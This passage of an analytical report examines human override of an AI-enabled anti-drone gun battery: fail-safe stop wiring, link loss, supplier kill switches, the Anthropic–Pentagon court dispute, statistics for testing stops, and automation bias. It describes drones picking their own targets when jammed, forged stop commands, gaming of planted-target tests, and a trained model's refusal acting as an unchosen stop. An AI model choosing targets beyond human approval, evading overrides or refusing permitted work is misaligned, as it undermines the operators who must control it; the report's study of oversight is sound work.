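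If a commander wants the operator to have at least 5 usable seconds, this battery cannot provide them against drones faster than roughly 71 m/s. For those drones the veto is close to a formality, so protection for the farm worker has to come from earlier decisions, such as closing sectors and keeping the field empty. Only tests with real crews can establish whether operators make good use of the seconds they do have.

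### From the button to the gun

If a stop command passes through the software that chooses targets, it depends on the component it is supposed to correct. That software may have frozen, an update may have broken the part that handles vetoes, or it may be so busy with four tracks that the command has to wait. The stop path should therefore run separately from the console to a switch in the firing circuit, the electrical circuit that sets off the rounds. With that circuit open, the gun cannot fire, whatever the software commands. Testers can also check this path by pressing the button and measuring the current, whereas they cannot try every state the software might be in. Similarly, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the chip company NVIDIA sells a computer security platform that can quarantine a misbehaving AI agent from separate hardware, without relying on the agent's own machine.

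The wiring should let the gun fire only while current flows through the stop line, so that a severed cable or a dead power supply stops the gun. If the switch needed power to stop the gun, the same damage would disable the override, and no one would notice until they pressed the switch. The drawback of this wiring is that one stray fragment through a cable could disarm the base. Two lines on different routes would keep the gun working after a single break, provided that pressing the switch opens both.

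A veto of one target among several is harder to build this way, because the firing circuit carries no information about which drone the gun is aiming at. Pressing the veto could open the circuit at once and keep it open until the software confirms that it has dropped that target. Without that confirmation, the gun would not fire. In a raid by four drones, the base would briefly be unable to fire at the other three, and a designer who has to meet a goal for drones shot down will object. The designer could instead send the single-target veto through the software alone and keep the separate circuit for the toggle. The single-target veto, which is the operator's everyday override, would then be less dependable than the toggle, and she should know that.

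She also needs to know whether the stop has worked. A lamp that lights when she presses the button shows only that she pressed it. If a sensor at the gun measured whether the circuit was open and sent the reading back, she would know whether she still had to do something else, such as shout to the crew.

Stopping should take one press, by anyone at the console, with no reason required. Restarting should take more, perhaps lifting a cover and pressing two separate controls, because a mistaken restart can kill someone, while a mistaken stop usually leaves time to put things right. During a raid, however, a mistaken stop can also kill people, because a drone at 40 m/s covers the 2,000 m to the base in 50 seconds. If restarting took two minutes, an operator who knew this would hesitate to stop the gun even when she should. A restart should therefore be deliberate but quick. It should also return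 the battery to the beginning of the sequence, with a new announcement and a new window for any drone still in view. If the gun resumed the attack it had suspended, lifting the stop would amount to an order to fire.

When a radio link joins the console to the gun, the enemy can send stop commands too. The usual defence is to attach a code to each message, computed with a secret key that only the console and the gun hold, and to include a counter so that nobody can record a genuine stop and replay it later. Computing the code takes negligible time, but if the operator has to spend 3 seconds typing one, her 16 usable seconds at 40 m/s become 13, and at 100 m/s her single usable second runs out before she finishes. She should instead prove her identity at the start of her shift, and the console should add the code to her commands automatically. After a repair, the key or counter in the console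 and the gun may no longer match, which would make the gun reject a genuine stop, so the crew should send a test stop after every repair.

How strictly the gun should authenticate stop commands depends on what it does when it loses contact. If it holds fire, an enemy with a jammer can stop it without forging a command, so strict authentication adds less protection. It still helps, because jamming has to continue for as long as the enemy wants the gun stopped and helps the base locate the jammer, while one forged message could turn the gun off until somebody noticed. A reasonable compromise is to let a stop command that fails the check hold the gun for a few seconds, but to require a full check before the gun stays disabled. Repeated forgeries would still be a nuisance, but not much worse than jamming. Commands to restart should always need the full check.

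### When the link fails

In supervised mode, an operator who agrees with an attack sends nothing, so the gun can't distinguish agreement from a cut link. A cable that carries the stop current solves this, because a break in the cable opens the firing circuit and stops the gun. A radio link needs a heartbeat, a short signal that the console sends at regular intervals to show that the operator could still intervene. If the heartbeat stops, the gun should treat the link as lost. The waiting time has to be shorter than the usable window. A gun that waits 2 seconds before declaring the link lost could fire on a drone flying at 100 m/s before detecting that nobody could veto the shot. If the wait is very short, brief interference will repeatedly stop the gun from firing.

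A weapon that detects a loss of contact can hold fire, return to its base, continue attacking a target that a person has already approved, or choose a new one. Holding fire suits the battery, which cannot move. Returning suits drones and vehicles, though a jammed drone may be unable to navigate home, and one that can may lead the enemy to the people who launched it. One of the bills before Congress would allow a weapon to continue attacking an approved target but forbid it from choosing a new one.

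The military case for letting a weapon choose a new target comes mostly from Ukraine. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones there are increasingly able to pick their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. If every drone turned back when it lost contact, a cheap jammer would protect any target near it. British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and one told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries are debating similar changes.

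An adversary's indifference is a reason to expect autonomous attacks from it, but it does not make a drone's own choice of target more accurate, and the military benefit depends on accuracy. Once the drone loses contact, its operators can no longer tell it that a column of vehicles has turned out to be an evacuation. If losing contact is also what allows the drone to choose its own targets, the enemy decides when that happens. A force that understood the rule could place decoys inside its jammed zone, or start jamming when civilians were on the road. Semafor also quotes a senior American special operations officer, who urged troops to be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

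Continuing the attack on an approved target is often a reasonable middle course when the target is fixed, such as a radar mast. If the target can move, the approval becomes less reliable with time. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a parked truck and the link fails 60 seconds before the drone arrives. In that time the truck could drive 900 m at 15 m/s, and a person walking at 1.5 m/s could reach it from 90 m away. The drone then has to find the truck again by its appearance. If the software selects a similar truck nearby, it has in effect chosen a new target, while everyone involved believes that it continued with the old one. The Bumblebee drone mentioned earlier depends on this kind of recognition. A time limit and a small permitted area around the approved position would catch many such errors. They would also let some genuine targets escape, so a commander should decide whether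 to accept that before launch, because nobody can do so afterwards.

Holding fire is most dangerous for the base when the enemy has cut the battery's link to begin an attack. The best answer is probably a staffed second control position beside the gun, with its own stop button. A commander with too few people might instead let the gun keep firing without a link in one sector, over ground the base has cleared. This is easier to justify than it would be for a roaming drone, since the gun stays put and shoots only at aircraft approaching the base. The gun would still be running without supervision, so the commander should authorize this explicitly and for a stated period. Otherwise it may happen because someone left a factory setting unchanged.

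### Who can turn the weapon off

Only the operator can act within 16 seconds. Her commander can close a sector in minutes and may know things she does not, such as that a survey flight is booked for the afternoon. The state that owns the battery can withdraw the whole type from service after an accident elsewhere, which takes days. These powers can conflict. If any stop takes effect regardless of who sends it, the worst result of a dispute is that the gun doesn't fire. The design must also settle who can lift a stop. A commander who can restart the gun without the operator's consent can overrule her veto, and during a raid he may have good reason to. If he does, he has taken over the decision to fire, and the system should treat the attack as his.

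The company that supplied the battery, or the AI model inside it, might also hold a switch. This could help because a manufacturer with several customers may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. But the company cannot see the farm worker, and it could not respond in 16 seconds even if it could. If the switch reached every battery the company had sold, an enemy who broke into its network could also use it to disable them all.

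Suppliers can affect a weapon's use without any such switch. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) explain that a supplier can build refusals into a model, change its behaviour with a new version, or withdraw access. It may also be the only party able to explain why the model suppressed a result. Wei and Shu suggest that a purchaser ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. They propose treating each model as a replaceable part behind state-owned software that controls routing, logging and the final approval of any action. They add that a system that stops when its model is unavailable may be safer but is brittle without a substitute. The paper is conceptual and leaves out the proprietary details of the design it promotes, so it offers no evidence of how well a substitution would work. In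 the battery, a replacement classifier would make different mistakes from the old one, and the crew could not trust it until someone had tested it.

### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 two federal courts had to consider whether an AI company could switch off a model that the American military was using. Anthropic had refused to drop two contractual limits on its model Claude, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and designated it a supply chain risk, which shut it out of sensitive military systems. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during operations. Two weeks later he told a court in California that the company was "reasonably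 likely" to do something of the kind.

The evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), however, suggested that Anthropic could not shut down its model remotely. According to a declaration that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut, once the company hands over the model it cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The version for national security users includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to requests, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The two limits on use existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. This account favors Anthropic, which supplied it, but the Pentagon's own systems and contractors were running the model, and the court found that the official record did not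 describe, even in outline, how a remote shutdown would work. A week after the declaration predicting a shutdown, Michael submitted another that dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In a later filing, the government said that real-time access was not its "true concern".

Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in the operational decision chain. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025 the company had said the Pentagon would have to call in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations apart from its usage policies. Even on Michael's account, the call would have allowed an exception to a contract term. It would not have stopped anything already running. A phone call would also be too slow to control a weapon, since it takes longer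 than most of the windows in the table above.

The government's concern about updates is more plausible. Anthropic cannot make small corrections to Claude as it could to ordinary software, so it trains a new model that completely replaces the old one. Before approving each new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it on realistic requests and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. A supplier intent on sabotage would therefore have to hide a fault that these tests miss and wait for the customer to install it. The tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But the court observed that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims.

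The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a challenge to a parallel designation under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude through training in each new version, while the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." By then, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. Neither court found that a kill switch existed, so they did not disagree on that point. The appeals court applied a statute that covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority read it as requiring no bad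 motive, while the dissenting judge thought it required deliberate subversion. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, record that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before.

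The appeals court also gave weight to refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges considered an episode in which Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency, along with the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. This was apparently the 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the California court traced to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model and which Anthropic helped to resolve. It is weak evidence that the military version would fail in combat, but in any weapon that contains a trained model, a refusal learned in training can act as a stop that nobody on the crew or at the company chose. If the battery relied on such a model to classify drones, testers would have to look for refusals as carefully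 as for mistaken targets.

Anthropic did have the power to decline to sell on other terms. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its contracts, and during the negotiations the company's chief executive offered to help move the department to another supplier. That kind of refusal works before a system is in service, but afterwards it becomes slow and expensive for the customer. The Pentagon's order suggests this, since it gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

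OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and, according to Transformer, said its safeguard was that its models would run only in the cloud and never on "edge devices", meaning computers inside the weapon itself. The reasoning is that a weapon making its own decisions in battle cannot rely on a distant data centre, because the enemy can cut the connection. Anthropic rejected this, according to reporting in The Atlantic, because drones can now work through networks that include cloud data centres, and the military will want to keep them connected whenever it can. Drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a cheap computer that decides in a split second whether something is a target, while everything else happens in the cloud. A cloud model could therefore contribute a great deal to an attack without being on board. When jamming cuts the connection, the onboard computer keeps working and may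 finish the attack with less information.

Running a model in the cloud also does not settle who can turn it off. That depends on who administers the servers and what the contract allows that party to do. The Pentagon reached Claude through partner platforms and outside cloud providers, and Anthropic still could not shut it down. OpenAI said it would keep running and updating the filters mentioned earlier, which suggests more ongoing access than Anthropic had. But The Verge's unnamed source said these filters would not be allowed to block a use the government had judged legal. If that is correct, OpenAI might have the technical means to stop some uses without the right to do so.

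The officer buying the battery can settle most of this in the contract. The manufacturer should have no remote access to a battery in service, and the crew should install updates only after testers have passed them, with the previous version on hand in case the new one fails. The manufacturer should have to report any dangerous fault at once to someone in the state's service who can withdraw the battery. The contract should also ensure that the software licence cannot disable the classifier when a payment is late, since that would give the vendor a kill switch, whether or not the company intended it.

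## Testing the override and the person who must use it

A contract can specify an override in detail, and the delivered battery's stop button can still fail one time in fifty. Testers have to measure how often the gun keeps firing after someone presses stop, and how often the operator fails to press it when the system has chosen a wrong target. A test rig can press the button thousands of times in a few days. Testing the operator is slower and less certain, because she learns from each trial and may take more care when she knows she is being watched.

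### What counts as a failed stop

Testers should agree on what counts as a failed stop before the first trial, because afterwards the manufacturer will have reasons to explain away bad results. For the battery, a stop fails if any round leaves the gun more than 1 second after the operator presses the control, since the designers assumed that delay when they calculated the veto window. A gun that stops firing after 1.4 seconds therefore fails, because the operator has lost 0.4 seconds that the console's countdown showed as usable.

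Even without a late shot, a stop has failed if the gun starts again without anyone restarting it, or if the console shows "stopped" while the firing circuit is still closed. After an operator vetoes a single drone, the software might lose it behind a row of trees and pick it up again under a new track number. The gun must not then fire at it without a new announcement.

A gun with a broken trigger would pass every trial under this definition because it never fires. The rig should therefore not press the button in perhaps one trial in five, chosen at random, and the gun should fire in those trials. Testers should also count the times the gun stops without a command. These are not failed stops, but a crew that sees many of them will start looking for ways around the mechanism.

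### Random moments and jamming

A tester who presses the veto button by hand will tend to press it when a target appears on the screen, and so may miss a fault that exists only for an instant at another time. Suppose the software ignores vetoes for 0.2 seconds while it hands a drone from the search sensor to the aiming sensor. If a drone flying at 40 m/s takes 25 seconds to come into range, a press at a random moment in those 25 seconds has a 0.8% chance of landing in the gap. There is about a 9% chance that 300 random presses would all miss it, and a tester who always pressed just after the target appeared would never find it.

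A computer should choose at random when to press the stop in each test. Testers should add extra presses around each change of state, such as the start of tracking or the command to fire. These extra presses are good at finding faults, but they concentrate on the worst moments, so testers should leave them out when estimating how often a stop fails in ordinary use.

When a jammer blocks the radio link completely, a stop command cannot arrive, and the gun should hold fire because the heartbeat has ended. Testers then measure the time from the start of the jamming to the last shot. Partial jamming is more dangerous. If half the messages get through, the gun may receive enough heartbeats to treat the link as working while the veto message is lost. A console that repeated the veto ten times would lose all ten only about once in a thousand presses if each loss were independent, but interference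 comes in bursts that can block all ten. Testers should raise the jamming in steps from nothing to a complete block and run a full set of trials at each step, including some with four drones on the screen, when the software is busiest.

During these trials, the testers need a way to cut the gun's power that depends on neither the link nor the software, because nobody at the range should rely for their safety on the stop function being tested. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the tugboat's captain. The article is an opinion piece and gives no technical detail.

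### Measuring the delay

To measure how quickly the override stops the gun, testers need instruments at both the button and the gun. A sensor on the button's contacts records the press. A current sensor on the firing circuit records when the circuit opens, and a high-speed camera at the muzzle records when the last round leaves. The battery's own log is a poor substitute because it may record when the software processed the command, not when the operator pressed the button. If the press waited in a queue for 0.6 seconds and the gun stopped 0.4 seconds after the software processed it, the log would show a delay of 0.4 seconds instead of the full second.

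Both signals should go to one recorder with one clock. If two recorders' clocks differ by 0.3 seconds, an override that took 1.2 seconds could be recorded as taking 0.9 and wrongly pass.

Thousands of live firings would be expensive and would wear out the barrel, so most trials can use a dummy load and measure the current in the firing circuit. A smaller number of live bursts are still needed to confirm that opening the circuit ends the firing, since a gun may fire one more round if the circuit opens mid-burst.

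### How many trials

If each stop fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 5%. If a battery completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is 3 divided by the failure rate they want to rule out, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If failures occur, testers need more trials to support the same claim.

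| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

These numbers hold only if the testers decide in advance how many trials they will run. A battery that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If the manufacturer may repeat the test, the chance of at least one clean run in five attempts is about 22%. If engineers repair a fault after a failure, the count should start again at zero, because the earlier trials tested the battery before the repair.

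The trials also have to be independent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of when people can stop checking work drafted by AI, uses the same rule of 3 and finds that 140 clean audits put the error rate below 2.1%. It concedes that calling the audits independent is generous, because they came from only 20 sets of documents. Similarly, 300 presses on one gun on one warm afternoon can't reveal a relay that sticks in the cold. Testers should spread the trials over several guns, days and restarts. They also need 300 trials under jamming and 300 without it, because a combined total could hide a failure that occurs only under jamming.

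Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often crews press stop. If an army has 50 batteries and each crew stops its gun 20 times a year, 1% would mean ten failed stops a year, and 0.1% would mean one. In some of those cases, the target would be a bird or an expendable drone. An automatic rig running one trial every 30 seconds can complete 3,000 trials in 25 hours, so cost is a weak reason to stop at 300.

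The same 300 trials also put a limit on the delay, since we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of stops are no slower than the slowest of the 300. If that one took 0.9 seconds, the designers' assumption of 1 second is reasonable. The average delay is less useful, because it could be 0.5 seconds even if an occasional stop takes 3.

### Why an operator may not press it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject automated advice that deserves more trust.

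*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they received advice that was randomly right or wrong and was described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer. Among people advised by the AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. A short course on AI might therefore make a battery's crew trust it more than they would with no course.

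The experiment counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measured reliance more than error. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 or so expected from guessing. For someone that unsure, following the advice may be sensible.

A newer experiment distinguishes between correct and incorrect AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed the AI in an estimated 8.3% of cases when it was wrong, and the civilians in 18.2%. Training may explain the gap, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered for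 a small course bonus and took the test three years after the civilians. They had also scored 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, though the estimates adjust for that.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than bias. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Roughly half the advice was correct, so the cadets' 229 rejections in 516 trials would mean that they ignored nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

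The 8.3% figure is probably optimistic for the battery. The cadets identified each aircraft before they saw any advice, but the battery's operator sees the software's label first unless the console shows her a picture before it. The experiment also could not measure how often people fail to act when nothing prompts them, which is the mistake testers most need to measure in the supervised mode.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). A crew's reliance on the software therefore depends partly on what the manufacturer tells them about it. *Counting the Bandages* found a much larger effect in reviews of client briefs drafted by AI. When reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were wrong and the real rate was 30%, they did no checking in 29 of 40 reviews,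 and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When they were told the real rate, they did some checking in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for a gun crew, but telling operators the software's real error rate, by type of object if possible, takes little effort.

The way the console presents its advice can also affect the operator's decision. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult questions, of which the AI got 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's leading answers helped people when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer. The battery's console could similarly ask the operator whether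 the object has fixed wings before displaying "hostile", but if the object is travelling at 100 m/s, she would have no time to answer.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, requiring people to correct the AI errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Similarly, an operator who must type a reason for each veto may veto less often. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, but a commander who staffed the console only with sceptics might miss real drones.

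Some reviewers do much better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked court filings with an AI assistant. They relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses. Court reviewers can reread the documents and are not under attack while they work. The result supports giving people who approve planned strikes the underlying evidence and time to read it, but it is much weaker evidence about an operator who has only 16 seconds.

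### When the whole unit trusts the machine

In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to tell friend from enemy. They describe a cascade of human and machine errors that began with a mistake in an automated decision aid, and add that the units' established practice was to use the automated settings by default.

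The battery's testers should test whole crews under the procedures they will actually use, with the crew's own commander giving the orders. A Patriot operator shown wrong labels in a quiet room might have questioned many of them, but that would have revealed little about a crew trained and accustomed to leaving the system alone. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation even if no individual is biased.

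People can also die when operators distrust a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Testers should therefore include trials in which the software correctly labels an object as harmless but a nervous crew wants to fire, as well as trials in which it mislabels a survey drone as hostile.

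### What approval rates reveal

Suppose the battery runs in the mode that requires approval, and the software recommends 1,000 targets over several months. Of these, 50 are wrong, and the operator rejects 10. Her approval rate is 99% whether or not those rejections were justified. If all 10 were justified, she approved 40 wrong targets. If only 6 were, she approved 44 and rejected 4 genuine threats.

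A high approval rate is evidence of poor review only when compared with the software's error rate. Suppose an operator rejects 10 of 1,000 recommendations. If 50 were wrong, she missed at least 40, but if only 5 were wrong, she could have caught them all. A low approval rate doesn't prove care either. With 50 wrong recommendations, an operator who rejected 200 at random would on average catch 10 of them and refuse 190 correct ones. The useful figures are the share of wrong targets she rejects and the share of right ones she refuses, and both require someone to establish afterwards which targets were wrong. An independent team could do this for a random sample that includes approved targets, using wreckage, flight records and recorded images. Investigators who look only at strikes that drew complaints will miss most of the errors.

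Secretary Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). That can be true even if the operator approves everything. In the supervised mode, the approval rate is even less informative because silence counts as approval.

### Seconds per target

Early reports on Lavender, a system Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, described officers as having only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues judge that this was likely incorrect. Relying on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute the controversial results to the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. Their view does not settle the matter, because they address it in a footnote and set the wider controversy aside.

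In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) accept that Israel and the United States both formally give a person the authority to approve or veto every AI-generated target, but argue from investigative reporting and legal analysis that the arrangement does not work as designed. They cite Jessica Dorsey, a Utrecht University professor, for the claim that only about 90% of the targets were legitimate. If that is right, every 1,000 recommendations would contain about 100 wrong ones, and reviewers who approved 95% of all recommendations would let through at least about 50 of those. The actual approval rate is not public.

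The two accounts may also measure different things. An officer who gives final confirmation in a few seconds may be relying on hours of work by analysts, or may be the only person who has looked at the target. To judge the claim, an investigator would need to know how long each person spent on a target and what evidence they saw. Short reviews would not become harmless if commanders accepted a lower level of confidence, because reviewers would then receive more wrong targets.

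Volume alone can make reviews short. A reviewer who must check 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven targeting software needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than two thousand support staff. Not all of those two thousand would have been checking targets, but the smaller cell has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

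Witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing in Washington on 16 September, told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA raised the shrinking time for decisions, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, spoke about auditing those decisions. Nobody on the witness list represented the Pentagon, so the hearing did not test the department's likely reply that faster targeting saves its own soldiers. Even if that is correct, it leaves open how many wrong targets reviewers catch at the faster pace, which the department could measure.

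### Planted targets and minimum review times

The most direct way to measure whether an operator will veto a wrong target is to plant false ones. Testers insert a recorded survey drone, labelled hostile, into the operator's display and see whether she vetoes it. The planted drone must exist only on the screen, with the firing circuit locked open for that track so that the weapon cannot fire at it, and the test team needs a way to remove it at once if a real attack begins. An operator could also hesitate over a real drone if she suspects it is a test, so commanders should probably run most of these tests in exercises and only a few on live duty.

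If an operator vetoes all of 30 planted false targets, the rule of 3 shows only that she misses fewer than about 10%. At one target per shift, the test takes 30 shifts. Planting them more often would shorten the test but make it less realistic, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. An operator who sees a false target every hour will be more alert than one who sees a real error every few months. *Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted errors can overstate how many natural ones people catch. Pooling results across the crew gives a firmer figure sooner but can hide one operator who misses half the planted targets.

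Crews and manufacturers can game tests that use planted false targets. An operator may learn that test drones move too smoothly or appear only when inspectors visit. A commander can put the best operators on the console during test week, and a manufacturer asked to supply the false targets can choose obvious ones. Testers should draw the false targets from the classifier's past mistakes, and an outside team should choose the timing. Testers should also include genuine threats and count how many the operator vetoes, because otherwise an operator who vetoed everything during test week would score perfectly.

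A minimum review time locks the approve button for a set period, so that nobody can approve a target in two seconds. For planned strikes, it also exposes a shortage of reviewers before the shortage causes deaths. With a minimum of 5 minutes, one person can review at most 96 targets in an eight-hour shift, so a headquarters that wants to approve 1,000 a day has to find eleven reviewers or approve fewer.

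Reviewers can easily get around a minimum review time, for example by opening ten targets at once, looking away for 5 minutes and then approving them all. Letting them open only one target at a time prevents this, but they can still wait out the time without examining the target. The minimum may also become the normal time, even for targets that need an hour. Testers can plant false targets under different minimums to check whether the extra time helps. If reviewers catch no more false targets with a 5-minute minimum than with a 1-minute minimum, the longer one delays strikes without improving detection.

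In the mode that needs approval, a 5-second minimum before approval would keep the battery's gun from firing at fast drones until they were well inside its range, if it fired at all. The supervised mode needs no approval, so the equivalent rule would forbid the gun to fire until the target had been on the screen for 5 seconds. Some commanders will refuse that rule because it would let a fast attacker approach during those 5 seconds without being fired on.

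### Scoring human control

Officials often say a system has a human "in the loop". In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) objects that the phrase does not specify how much human involvement is enough, and wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard instead. Several researchers have tried to quantify such control.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* scores a weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and adds the weighted scores. Override has a weight of 0.30. Understanding the system and predicting its actions have weights of 0.25 each, and time to intervene and the audit trail have 0.10 each. For one mix of civilian and military targets, the pass mark is 0.875.

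A weapon can pass on its total score despite a fatal weakness. The paper acknowledges that a weapon with perfect scores on everything else and only 0.60 for override gets 0.88 and passes. The low weight on time is a bigger problem for the battery. Against a drone flying at 125 m/s, the operator has no time to veto, so the battery would score 0 for time. With perfect scores on everything else, its total would still be 0.90, which also passes. The battery would fail the separate check that the paper requires on each dimension, but an official who reads only the total would not see this.

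The paper's weights are illustrative and have no data behind them. When three copies of a language model scored the same cases from the written criteria, their scores agreed closely. All three gave the paper's only passing example, a hypothetical defensive system, between 0.80 and 0.82, which is below the pass mark. The paper had given it 0.91. They also scored all eleven real cyber operations well below the pass mark, as the paper had. The method may therefore be able to identify very poor control, but it can't yet certify good control. The officer buying the battery would do better to set a minimum standard for each measured quantity, such as the failure rate of stops, the slowest delay and the share of planted targets that crews veto, and to reject any battery that misses one.

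*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, to estimate a person's share in causing outcomes. If the operator approves everything, anyone who knows the software's recommendation can predict the result, and her share is zero. If she decides without regard to the recommendation, her share is much larger. This estimate has an advantage over the weighted score because it depends on how she behaves with the system, not on what the designer claims about the button. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compares the model's predictions with people's measured contribution in experiments and with how responsible they felt. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) presents a further demonstration as an initial step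 and leaves more complex automation to future work.

The measure is an average over many decisions, so it cannot be used to determine who caused the farm worker's death. It also ignores whether an operator's influence was good. An operator who vetoed drones by tossing a coin would score far better than a colleague who correctly agreed with an accurate classifier, because nobody could predict her vetoes from the software's output.

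## What the engagement log must record

To find out who caused the farm worker's death, an investigator needs a record of that engagement detailed enough to check what the operator, her commander and the manufacturer remember. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) argued that event logging should be obligatory for AI systems, including lethal ones, much as aircraft carry flight data recorders. The US Navy needed such a record in 1988, after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

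### What the USS Vincennes recorded

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board. The crew believed it was an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system was recording to magnetic tape. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the tapes to reconstruct the aircraft's path second by second and to identify the buttons that many of the console operators had pressed. The tapes contradicted the ship's report on almost every important point.

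| | Ship's report that day | Tapes, at missile launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | Military code used by Iranian F-14s | Civilian code only |

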